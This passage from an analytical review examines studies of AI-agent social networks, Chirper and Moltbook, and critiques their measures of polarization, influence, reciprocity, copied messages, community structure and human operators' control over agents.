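| Polarization | How one-sided the average account's follows are, from 0 (balanced) to 1 | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

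Chirper's polarization score was about twice that of human networks, but its assortativity was less than a quarter of theirs. Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents clustered less than people but were more polarized, and they call for further study.

The imbalance between the two camps explains most of the contradiction. Since 84.4% of the political agents were liberal, random following would have put about 74% of ties within the same camp (0.844² + 0.156²). A same-group ratio of 1.23 raises this to about 91%, which sounds like strong separation.

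Assortativity compares the same 91% with a different baseline. It asks how many same-side ties would occur by chance if every agent kept its actual number of ties, so it allows for one camp being better connected than the other. A score of 0 means no more than chance, and 1 means complete separation. For 91% to yield a score of only 0.13, the baseline must have been about 90%:

(0.91 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.1

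The exact inputs give an assortativity of 0.13. A baseline this high implies that liberals, who made up 84% of the agents, accounted for roughly 95% of the ends of all ties, so conservatives had few ties of any kind. In an evenly divided network of people, an assortativity of 0.58 would mean 79% same-side ties against 50% expected, an excess of 29 points compared with one point here.

By the same arithmetic, if about 9% of ties crossed between the camps and conservatives held only about 5% of the ends of those ties overall, roughly four in five of conservatives' ties were with liberals. Two conservatives were only slightly more likely to be linked than a conservative and a liberal. These figures are approximate, because they come from rounded numbers and assume that each camp's share of follows given equalled its share received. But they suggest that the conservatives were a scattered minority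 rather than a faction with dense ties of its own.

The polarization score measures how far the political balance of an account's follows departs from an even split. An agent that chose accounts at random from the 1,988 would follow a list that was 84.4% liberal and would score 2 × (0.844 − 0.5) = 0.69. If it favoured well-connected accounts, its list would be about 95% liberal and it would score about 0.9. The reported 0.78 lies between the two, so agents with no political preference could have produced it. In an evenly divided population, random following would produce a score near 0, at least for accounts with long lists. The comparison with people therefore reflects Chirper's liberal majority more than hostility between its camps.

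That majority may come from the people who wrote the descriptions or from the models, since earlier research has found that language models often lean liberal. Hashemi and Macy found that conservative posts were angrier and more toxic on average, and liberal ones more joyful. Since the agents were playing characters, this difference in tone may reflect what the models associate with conservatives.

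### Influence or a shared drift

Hashemi and Macy also argue that agents influenced each other. Their main evidence is that the similarity between connected agents grew sixfold over a year of connection. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents with no backstory, so agents slowly acting out similar backstories can't explain the rise.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a sixfold rise means it started no higher than about 0.17. Agents that followed each other had little in common at first, which qualifies the finding that they chose similar accounts.

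Hashemi and Macy report the rise only for connected agents, with no comparison to unconnected ones. Suppose connected agents rose from 0.10 to 0.60. If random pairs stayed at 0.05, agents evidently moved towards their neighbours. But if random pairs rose from 0.05 to 0.55, the whole site was drifting towards one style, and being connected made hardly any difference. Agents without backstories would have joined a general drift too.

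Their other figures point towards drift. When a tie formed, followed accounts were 1.91 times as similar to their followers as strangers were. If strangers' similarity had stayed constant while followed accounts' grew sixfold, followed accounts would have ended up more than 11 times as similar as strangers. But members of the same community were only 1.22 times as similar as outsiders. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because most members of a large community don't follow each other and the community figure averages a whole year of posts. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain unless strangers also became much more alike.

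Changes in the underlying models are a likely cause. According to Fadaei and colleagues, Chirper moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023 and ran agents on a changing pool of models. Such a switch changes the style of thousands of agents at once, whoever they follow. Hashemi and Macy found that an AI-text detector recognised Chirper posts more easily as the year went on, and suggest that agents were reinforcing each other's style. New models could also have made the posts easier to detect, as could the agents' habit of rereading their own old posts.

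Hashemi and Macy's prediction test shows more clearly how much the neighbours mattered. They trained a small language model to predict whether an agent was for or against humans, using 1,000 agents of each kind. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's members that the model identifies. Random guessing would score about 50.

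| Information given to the model | F1, stance on humans | F1, political leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Backstory | 80.1 | 64.2 |
| Backstory and neighbours' posts | 81.4 | 65.8 |
| Backstory and neighbours' opinions | 83.3 | 68.0 |
| All three | 83.3 | 69.2 |

They conclude that social interactions are critical to understanding the agents. For the stance on humans, nearly the reverse seems true. The backstory alone raises the score from about 50 to 80, and everything known about the neighbours adds another three points. The test set was 200 of the 2,000 agents, so the rise in accuracy from 83.1% to 85.3% means four or five more were classified correctly. Much of the disagreement about humans was therefore already present in the characters people had created.

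For politics, neighbours' opinions improve the prediction more, by about five points, and the agent's backstory explains less. But a neighbour's opinion can improve a prediction without having influenced the agent. If liberal agents tend to follow liberal agents, knowing whom an agent follows helps predict its politics even if it has never changed its mind.

Fadaei and colleagues ran the best test of influence on Chirper, though only for gendered language. They modelled how much each agent's score changed from one week to the next:

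change = φ × (own score last week) + γ × (average score of followed accounts last week) + agent effect + week effect

The agent effect absorbs whatever is constant about an agent, such as a backstory that makes it write in a feminine style. The week effect absorbs anything that shifts all agents equally, including a change of model if it has the same effect on each of them. γ then measures an agent's tendency to move towards the accounts it follows.

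For most of the year γ was close to zero, and it was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48. In those weeks, if the average of the accounts an agent followed was one standard deviation more feminine, the agent's own change the next week was 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations further in that direction.

The accounts an agent follows can also be reacting to the agent, or to the same events as the agent. Fadaei and colleagues therefore re-estimated γ using only the part of the followed accounts' scores that could be predicted from accounts two steps away, which the agent did not follow. This gave larger effects for the same weeks, 0.07 and then 0.25.

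The second method works only if accounts two steps away influence the agent only through the accounts in between, which is doubtful on Chirper. If the feed still worked as He and colleagues describe, it also included popular posts, search results and random posts, so an agent could read the distant accounts directly. The larger estimates may therefore be too high. The smaller ones are probably more accurate, and they would mean that agents on Chirper did influence each other's language, but only slightly and only late in the year.

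## Moltbook: communities, replies and copied messages

Moltbook had thousands of topic forums within days of its launch, but most were empty, so the number of forums is weak evidence that its agents had sorted themselves into communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the site's first three and a half days, up to the morning of 31 January. In that time, 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The site had 4,532 forums, 98% of them created on 30 January, the day it became widely known, but only 486 had any posts. The largest, m/general, held 67.8% of all posts, and m/introductions came second with 5.5%.

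Later data show much the same pattern. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, found posts in 7,240 forums up to 31 July, while De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted 33,324 forums by 6 October. These counts are two months apart, but they suggest that over three quarters of the forums never had a post. From the launch to the end of July, m/general had about ten times as much activity as the next most active forum. Moltbook uses m/general in its posting examples, and every new agent joins it and four other forums by default.

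A forum with posts may still have no community. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied the site up to 8 February and found that 68.6% of the forums with posts had only one agent posting in them. They also found that 88.3% of posting agents used a single forum. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because two thirds of those agents posted only once and could not have used a second forum.

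The larger forums rarely kept to one subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that only 12 of the 863 forums with at least ten posts were clearly focused. AI and technology was the most common topic in 80% of the 863 forums, including m/philosophy.

Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit as it was in the first half of 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own forums. They measured how similar the posts' titles were in meaning. Posts within a Moltbook forum were more alike than posts within a subreddit, but different Moltbook forums were also more alike than different subreddits. Agents writing about the same few subjects everywhere would produce both results, so the similarity within forums need not contradict the finding that they lacked focus. The forums' names also matched their contents less well than subreddits' names did,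 and the match got worse over the six months.

The same researchers grouped forums that had an unusual number of commenters in common. On Reddit, the forums in a group had an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.34 when they shuffled the forums between groups. On Moltbook, the figures were 0.43 and 0.35. People who commented in one subreddit tended to comment in others on related subjects, but agents had only a slight tendency to do this.

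### Short paths between strangers

Holtz also mapped the replies, drawing a tie from each agent to every agent whose post or comment it had answered. If the direction of the ties is ignored, two agents were an average of 2.91 steps apart, slightly closer than Facebook users were in the early 2010s. Holtz warns that many networks with no social life also have short paths, so this figure doesn't by itself show that the agents formed a closely connected society.

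A single prolific commenter can create short paths between many agents. If one account comments on posts by 1,000 different agents, each of them is two steps from the other 999, even if no two of them have ever interacted. Moltbook had accounts like this. In Holtz's data, the median agent had replied to just one other agent, while the mean was 11.7. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which covers the site up to 4 February, one account had 16,879 ties in a network of 22,021 agents, and the average path was only 2.39 steps.

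The average clustering coefficient can similarly overstate how tight-knit agents are. An agent's coefficient is the share of pairs of its contacts that are linked to each other, so an agent whose only two contacts are prolific commenters scores 1 if those two have ever replied to each other. Holtz found an average of 0.47 when every agent counted equally, but 0.043 across the whole network, where small accounts carry less weight.

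De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity on Moltbook over eight months was also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few accounts produced much of the content and most produced very little. The rate of new comments on a post was roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post attracted comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Earlier research had found a similar decline on Twitter. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia conclude that the collective dynamics of agents and people share structural similarities.

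These similarities can arise without any conversation. A script that comments every second creates the same inequality as a popular writer with a lot to say. The most active long-running account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. If agents mostly read the newest posts, older posts will receive fewer comments whatever they contain.

### Threads with comments but few answers

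Reply depth and reciprocity are better evidence of social exchange, because they rise only when one agent answers another. Both were low in the first days. Holtz found a mean reply depth of 1.07, where 1 is a direct comment on a post, and a maximum of 5. Human threads on Reddit commonly reach a depth of ten or more when a conversation develops. The median time to a post's first comment was 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments never received a reply.

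Zerhoudi and colleagues also found shallow threads in data up to 9 March. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment had a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found a much lower share of completely flat threads, 13.2%, but this may be because they measured only threads with 25 to 99 comments. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had two commenters, and a thread with only one or two comments has little chance of becoming deep. Even among the larger threads, the median depth of the deepest comment was only level 3.

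Larger threads were wider but hardly deeper. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia estimate that width, the largest number of comments at any one level, grows with the total number of comments *n* as n^1.1, while depth grows as n^0.1. A thread with ten times as many comments would be about 13 times as wide but only about 1.3 times as deep.

This also explains an apparent resemblance to Reddit. Researchers often divide a thread's depth and width by the square root of its size, *n*, to compare threads of different sizes. On both sites, this scaled depth halves when the scaled width doubles. On Moltbook this happens because depth barely changes as threads grow. If depth stays at 3 and width is proportional to *n*, scaled depth shrinks as 1/√*n* and scaled width grows as √*n*, so their product stays the same. A long list of mostly unanswered comments can therefore produce the same curve as a branching conversation.

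The agents may have been capable of conversation even though their threads were flat. Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. The new version made answering those replies the first priority. Agents took part in 13.1% of the threads they had started before the change and 12.7% after it, but the second figure covers only four days. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report that the distribution of thread depths had one peak at launch and two over the longer period, which could mean that some agents later began answering more often.

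The high share of posts that received comments, an early sign of sociability, did not last. Holtz found that 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, but by October the figure was 44%, excluding posts flooded with spam. Most of the drop probably came early. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 5 February, when Moltbook told agents to visit every half hour, and found that the share fell from 90% to 32%. Agents were writing more posts than they commented on.

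### Copied messages

Many of the comments were copies. Holtz found that 34.1% of all messages, including posts and comments, were exact duplicates. Some of the duplicates advertised cryptocurrencies. Another message, which began "this hits different. i've been thinking about this exact", appeared 1,557 times, though it might have seemed like a personal reply to someone who saw it only once.

Holtz writes that seven templates made up 16.1% of messages, but the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, about 7.5% of the 128,906 posts and comments. Copying may therefore have been less concentrated in a few templates than Holtz states. The overall duplication rate does not depend on the 16.1% figure.

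Holtz compared random pairs of non-duplicate messages and found that only 0.20% shared more than half their vocabulary. Holtz concludes that agents copied templates word for word and did not rephrase them.

Sampling random pairs of messages is a poor way to find rephrased templates. Removing the duplicates leaves about 85,000 messages. If 3,800 of them were variations on one template, the chance that both messages in a random pair were variations would be (3,800 / 85,000)², or 0.20%. So the result is compatible with thousands of adapted copies. Holtz's list includes two versions of the same coin advertisement.

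Copying continued after the launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia looked for posts where fewer than half the comments were unique or where there was fewer than one author for every five comments. These made up 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of those collected. The site's total of 19 million comments therefore greatly overstates how much agents said to each other.

### Why reciprocity ranges from 1% to 20%

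Estimates of reciprocity on Moltbook differ by a factor of twenty, although the studies cover overlapping dates.

| Study | Data up to | What counts as a tie | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 19.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | Comments on posts only, up to 100 per post | 1.0% |
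| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | Interactions between agents, with some deeper replies missing | 3.3% |

All four percentages are shares of ties, not of pairs. In Holtz's network, 6,899 pairs of agents had ties in both directions.

Most of the gap between Holtz and Price probably comes from what they counted. Suppose agent P publishes a post, and Q, R and S comment on it. P replies to Q's comment. Q then publishes a post, and R comments on it. If replies to comments count, there are five ties, and the two between P and Q are mutual. If only comments on posts count, P's reply to Q is left out and no tie is mutual.

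If an account also leaves the same advertisement under posts by 15 agents and none of them answer, this adds 15 one-way ties. In the last case, there is no advertiser, but the study runs a week longer, and during that week S publishes a post and P comments on it.

| What the researcher counts | Ties | Returned ties | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and replies | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Comments on posts only | 4 | 0 | 0% |
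| Comments and replies, with the advertiser | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Comments and replies, a week longer, without the advertiser | 6 | 4 | 67% |

P, Q, R and S behave the same way in the first three rows, yet reciprocity ranges from 0% to 40%.

The real data fit this explanation. Holtz found an average of 0.07 replies per comment, or roughly 8,000 replies in all, slightly more than the 6,899 mutual pairs. Li and colleagues counted 19,580 replies, and their reciprocity figure implies about 13,500 mutual pairs. In both datasets, agents answering commenters under their own posts could account for nearly all the mutual ties. Price and colleagues collected only direct comments on posts, so they could not see these answers. They found that two agents rarely commented on each other's posts.

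Mass commenters also lower reciprocity, though a single one has a limited effect. The busiest account in Li and colleagues' network was involved in about 8% of all ties. Even if none of those ties were returned, removing the account would raise reciprocity only from 12.9% to about 14%.

A longer study period could raise or lower the share of ties that are returned. Agents that stay have more time to answer, but new accounts that comment once and leave add one-way ties. Price and colleagues found that 46% of accounts acted only once, and that the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes. Li and colleagues counted ties the same way as Holtz over a few more days and found a lower share, so one-way ties grew faster than returned ones in that first week. Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure of 3.3% is probably too low, because their main crawl missed some of the deeper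 replies.

Measured reciprocity in human groups also depends on how a tie is defined. *A cross-cultural dataset on the structure of social networks* (2026) examined support networks in many small communities. Median reciprocity was between 0.2 and 0.3 for each kind of support, but 0.46 when the researchers combined all kinds, because a household that received one kind of help might return another. Holtz's 19.7% is just below the range for a single kind of support, so it would not by itself show that agents are less sociable than people.

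### Replies and follows

Holtz and Zerhoudi both compare Moltbook with human platforms where reciprocity is between 22% and 70%. Some of these figures describe follows, including the 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for Twitter. Follows are easier to reciprocate than replies because a follow lasts until someone cancels it, and an agent can return it at any time with a single action. Returning a reply requires writing something, usually while the thread is still visible.

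The same problem affects comparisons with Chirper, where 42.8% of follows were mutual. That is far above any figure for Moltbook, but it does not show that Chirper's agents talked to each other more. Holtz could not calculate a matching figure for Moltbook because the site released each agent's follower count but no full list of who followed whom. Until late February, Moltbook also instructed agents to be very selective about following, so a low rate of mutual follows might only have shown that they obeyed.

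Di Ciocco and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building comment networks for both Moltbook and early Reddit. They counted how often each pattern of connections among three accounts occurred. It was more common on Moltbook for one account to comment on two others and get no response from either, while patterns in which accounts commented on each other were more common on Reddit. Reddit in 2008 differed from Moltbook in many other ways, but this is good evidence that Moltbook had less back-and-forth than a human forum at a similar stage.

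### Groups in the reply network

Researchers have also looked for groups of agents that replied to each other more than to outsiders. They usually measure how strongly agents divide into such groups by modularity, which is the share of ties inside groups minus the share expected by chance. If half of all ties fall inside groups and a fifth would by chance, modularity is 0.3. Holtz found 14 groups with a modularity of 0.303. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a modularity of 0.352 in a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, and called the division relatively weak.

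The algorithms search for the grouping with the highest modularity score, so they can find a positive score even in a random network. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) therefore compared the site's network on 2 February with randomly rewired versions, much as He and colleagues had done for Chirper, and found substantially higher modularity in the real network. Moltbook's agents had some denser clusters, which partly meets the first test of a faction.

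Timing alone could create some clustering, even if agents had no preference for each other's company. An agent that wakes at a certain time and comments on the newest posts will tend to see the same posts as other agents awake then. Hou and Ji's rewired networks do not rule this out, because they ignore when agents were active.

The boundaries of the clusters are also uncertain. Li and colleagues found 18 groups with one algorithm and 109 with another. Price and colleagues set their algorithm to look for smaller groups and found 56. In their comment network, 69.6% of linked pairs were agents from different groups.

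Ting and colleagues' sample shows little sign of conversation inside the groups. Their figures for average ties and density imply a network of about 380 agents, which they divided into 366 components. Two agents share a component only if each can reach the other by following replies in the direction they were sent, so any two agents that had replied to each other would be in the same one. With so many components, at most a few dozen agents can have exchanged replies with another agent. The sample missed most of the site's comments, so the true number was probably higher, but the groups in the sample consist almost entirely of one-way ties.

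The network studies did not test whether the groups they found held different opinions, so they don't show whether any group shared a position that others rejected. There was little visible opposition. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that downvotes made up 0.31% of votes on posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model to classify how comments related to what they answered and found conflict in only 0.01% of cases. That figure is suspiciously low, and the model, which was trained on human debates and social media, may have missed politely worded disagreement. Still, 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered, so most neither opposed nor supported anyone.

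Most accounts were active so briefly that they are unlikely to have been lasting members of any group. Di Ciocco and colleagues found tens of thousands of accounts that were active for less than two weeks, but only hundreds at each duration from three months up. Those long-lived accounts could have formed stable groups, but none of these studies checked, which would require identifying groups in one month and seeing whether the same agents were still together in later months.

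Evidence that members favoured each other is harder to get. Moltbook publishes how many votes a post receives but not who cast them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a group votes as a bloc.

The closest thing to a faction in these studies is a cluster of 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. Price and colleagues found it by linking agents that had posted in the same forums. Almost every member was linked to every other, and the accounts kept to a narrow set of forums. But the links only show where the accounts posted, and one person could have produced the whole pattern by creating all 14 to promote Nano.

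## How much Moltbook's human operators explain

The doubt about who was behind the 14 Nano accounts extends to all of Moltbook. A human operator can shape what appears under an agent's name in three ways. They can post by hand, writing the text and submitting it with the agent's credentials. They can prompt the agent to post, perhaps on a given topic. Or they can write the agent's persona file beforehand and then leave the agent alone.

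Suppose an operator wants support for the view that agents should delete their logs. If the operator writes the post by hand, it involves no agent behaviour. If the operator types "post something in favour of deleting logs", the model supplies the wording, but the operator chooses the opinion and the timing. If the persona file says "you believe agents should delete their logs", the agent may argue for this for weeks with whichever agents it meets. The agent chooses whom to answer only in this last case, which is also when it would look most like a loyal member of a camp.

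### Posting by hand

Any agent's owner could post by hand from the first day. Moltbook gives each agent an API key, a password that programs send with every request, and a request looks the same whether an agent or a person sends it. In early February 2026 the Wired journalist Reece Rogers got onto the site by copying and running the commands in its instructions for agents.

For a short time, strangers could also post as other people's agents. On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that let them read and change the site's data, including about 1.5 million agents' keys. The flaw doesn't show how often people posted as someone else's agent.

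The figure of about 17,000 owners comes from the same data and gives an average of 88 agents each. Most registered agents never wrote anything, so this average doesn't mean that every conversation was one person talking to themselves through dozens of agents. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 20,894 agents with at least one post on 2 February, about 1.3% of those registered.

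Among agents that did write, ownership was much less concentrated. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) counted 18,651 Twitter accounts as owners in data covering 22,020 active agents. There were probably fewer people than accounts, since one person can hold several. About 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, and 31% of the agents had names that came in batches, such as "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2". The largest batch had 167 agents.

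Later in February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a garbled arithmetic puzzle meant to admit programs and keep people out. Models solve it in seconds, but the five-minute limit gives a patient person time to solve it by hand, or anyone time to paste it into a chatbot. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people could get past the test in both ways and so could keep posting through scripts.

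Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a language model had taken part. It would not detect whether an operator had told the agent what to post.

### Timing as a sign of prompting

Operators prompt their agents in a private chat, so outsiders have to infer when they have done so. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days, called the question of who wrote what "fundamentally ambiguous". Li argues that the timing of posts can answer it.

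The heartbeat at first brought agents to Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more. The argument is that an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and that an operator who types "post something now" breaks the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Four gaps of 4 hours give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, which gives a coefficient of 1.3.

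Li classifies accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. The paper has two early versions, five days apart, with quite different results.

| | Version of 7 February | Version of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 5 February | 10 February |
| Posts needed for a label | 3 | 5 |
| Authors with a label | 7,807 of 22,020 | 9,838 of 55,932 |
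| Regular (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The second version attributes the change to the longer period and to excluding comments from the calculation. Either way, whether "human-influenced" accounts are a majority depends on methodological choices unrelated to how people used their agents.

In the first version, Li supported the timing labels with other signs of human involvement. The share of agents whose owners had no Twitter followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the least regular. The association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.11, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). A score for promotional, task-like or scripted-sounding content also rose, from 0.057 to 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, but timing explained only 3.3% of its variation. Numbered names showed no clear trend.

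In the larger dataset, the timing labels were no longer linked to content or ownership. Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, and neither result was statistically significant. Li now describes the three signs as separate dimensions of human influence. That is possible, but Li wrote in the first version that timing labels would show no relationship with content or owners if they captured only random variation. By that standard, this result counts against the method.

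Li also notes that none of the site's viral topics, among them its religion and its manifestos, began with a regular account. But only four of the six first posters had enough posts to be labelled. Since 26.5% of accounts are regular, four accounts picked at random would include no regular one 29% of the time (0.735⁴), even if the labels were meaningless. The result therefore gives the labels little support, though the paper treats it as independent validation.

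### How an unattended agent can look irregular

Moltbook went offline after the database exposure, for about 44 hours according to Li. Consider an agent that posts exactly every four hours, with nobody prompting it, and whose record contains nine normal gaps and the shutdown:

mean = (9 × 4 + 44) / 10 = 8 hours

standard deviation = √[(9 × (4 − 8)² + (44 − 8)²) / 10] = √144 = 12 hours

coefficient of variation = 12 / 8 = 1.5

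The shutdown alone raises this agent's coefficient from 0 to a value that counts as human-influenced. More posts would lower it only slowly. With one long gap among *n* gaps, the coefficient is 10√(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 10), which is 1.45 for 20 gaps and 1.17 for 50. The agent would need nearly 80 posts to get below 1.0, about two weeks' worth at that rate.

Neither version's methods mention leaving the shutdown out of the calculation, which would be the obvious solution. The second version excludes gaps of less than a second as duplicate submissions, but describes no upper limit.

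Li's figures for shorter periods suggest that the shutdown affected the labels. Among authors active from 3 to 6 February, 47.9% were regular, and from 7 to 10 February 39.3% were, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. Some of this difference is expected, because a longer period catches more changes in an agent's habits. The shutdown also can't explain all the irregularity, since only 9.2% of authors were regular between 30 January and 2 February, before the site came back. It probably accounts for some of the irregular labels, but we can't tell how many from the paper.

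An agent can also visit without posting. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). This is 0.71 for an agent that posts on half its visits and 0.89 for one that posts on a fifth of them. An agent must post on more than three quarters of its visits to be classified as autonomous, so one that posts more selectively is wrongly classified as possibly human-directed.

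Changes in the schedule have a similar effect. Moltbook switched to half-hourly visits on 5 February. An agent that followed the switch, posting on 20 visits four hours apart and then on 100 visits half an hour apart, would score 1.2. OpenClaw's default instructions also tell agents not to message their owners between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent. An agent that applied this rule to Moltbook as well and posted every hour during the day would score about 1.3.

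Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked at the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their data, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine scored above 0.7, which they call irregular. But the agents' median gaps were under four minutes, and 26% of gaps were shorter than a second. No person types that fast, so the researchers attribute the irregularity to scripts that run in bursts and then stop. A person presumably started each script, but that is different from interrupting an agent's normal routine.

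The method can also overstate autonomy, because it gives a perfect score to an account whose operator schedules the same advertisement every four hours.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li also uses the shutdown to test the labels. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's key, so an agent could return only after its operator entered a new one. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% of all authors. Li suggests that people actively directing their agents noticed the restart first, while agents on a timer had to wait for their operators.

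The labels seem to come from the whole record rather than only from posts made before the shutdown, which would weaken this evidence. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record, and that gap is enough to get an agent on a four-hour timer labelled irregular. The comparison group includes agents that left before the shutdown or joined after it, which have no such gap. Early returners could therefore have been overwhelmingly labelled "irregular" even if all of them ran on a timer.

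Li repeats both percentages and the test statistic in the second version, although 54.8% of authors were irregular under its new rules. Li also writes there that heartbeat agents "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", citing the 47.9% of authors who were regular from 3 to 6 February. Li therefore takes both irregular agents returning first and regular agents returning first as confirmation of the same method. It is also unclear why agents on a timer would have needed no help from their operators, since the reset applied to all of them.

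The length of the shutdown is uncertain as well. The methods section dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. The introduction gives 1 February as the date the site went offline, which fits the 44 hours better. But Li also counts 101 comments by four mass-commenting accounts on 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. The site may have been only partly offline, or offline for less time than Li assumes.

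A fairer test would label agents using their posts from before the shutdown and then compare how quickly the two groups returned. Even this test would partly measure how attentive the owners were. An owner who entered the new key within an hour might then have left the agent alone for a month.

### The half-life of human influence

Li also claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, with a half-life of 0.65 steps down a thread. If this were right, operators could start conversations but would soon lose control of them. Li calculated the figure by fitting a curve to the number of words at each depth.

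| Version and type of thread | Original post | Direct comment | Reply to a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, irregular author | 108 words | | 19 words |
| 7 February, regular author | 113 words | | 22 words |
| 12 February, irregular author | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
| 12 February, regular author | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

In the first version, the length falls by just over 80% in both kinds of thread, which shows that agents, like people, write shorter replies than posts. Because the decline is the same with and without the supposed human influence, it can't measure how fast that influence disappears.

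In the second version, the two kinds of thread differ, with half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 steps in Li's estimate. This result comes from 267 threads that went deep enough. The curve also fits the regular authors' threads badly, because exponential decay is steepest at the start, while in these threads the length stays level for one step and then drops.

Another result reversed between the versions. In the first, threads started by regular authors received more comments on average (24.8 against 21.8), which Li took as a sign that agents preferred content from other autonomous agents. In the second, threads started by irregular authors received more (24.3 against 14.7), and Li's explanation was that people write posts to attract attention. In neither version did Li measure whether an operator's opinion or topic carried over into the replies, which is what matters in judging whether one person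 can lead a group of agents.

### What a persona file can do

Timing also provides no evidence about instructions that an operator wrote in advance. An agent that posts exactly every four hours may be following a page of detailed opinions. 10a Labs describes agents on Moltbook as "closer to directed personas than independent actors".

The week-long field study by Wilson and colleagues is the best evidence of how much such instructions can do, because the researchers knew exactly what each agent had received. One of their thirteen agents kept all of OpenClaw's defaults. Of the others, four had different persona files, four had different base models, and four had different operating rules, which limit what an agent may do by itself. All except the four with different base models ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A timer woke each agent about 400 times.

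| What the researchers changed | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Forums used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent) | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Persona file (four agents) | 9–261 | 0–23.4 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Base model (four agents) | 96–216 | 0–2.6 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules and memory (four agents) | 66–93 | 5.0–18.6 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |

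Among the persona agents, the longest average length was 28 times the shortest. The ratio was 2.3 among the models and 1.4 among the operating rules. These ratios depend on the settings the researchers picked. They designed the four personas to be as different as possible, and ordinary operators' files presumably differ less.

The guardrails had little apparent effect on how often the agents disagreed. Two agents had to check before each post whether it was necessary, accurate and safe, and had to avoid strong opinions. The other two could take any position. The restricted pair averaged 5.9 disagreement phrases per 100 sentences, and the unrestricted pair 6.0. This measure is crude because it counts words like "but" and "however".

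All four scored well below the default agent's 10.8, possibly because they received a different wake-up message. The default agent received instructions to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", and the default persona encourages opinions. These four received instructions to follow their operating rules, and agents in the model comparison received instructions only to engage with the platform. The wording may explain some of the differences reported as effects of rules or models. The study used one agent per setting and no significance tests, so its results can't separate these causes.

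The agent most relevant to factions is the "Contrarian". Before it saw any posts, its operators wrote a file instructing it to seek out threads with strong consensus or hype and offer the view that no one else had voiced. It disagreed far more often than the default agent and asked three times as many questions. An observer who saw only its posts might think that it had come to oppose the majority while on Moltbook, and ten agents with the same file would look like an opposition party.

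Wilson and colleagues did not test whether agents with similar files side with one another, though they propose this for future work.

### How much agents resemble their owners

Outside experiments, individual owners have a detectable but small influence on their agents. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and measured the correlation between agents and owners on 43 writing features, such as how often they mentioned cryptocurrency, how negative they sounded and how many capital letters they used. A positive correlation for cryptocurrency, for example, means that owners who tweet more about it tend to have agents that post more about it.

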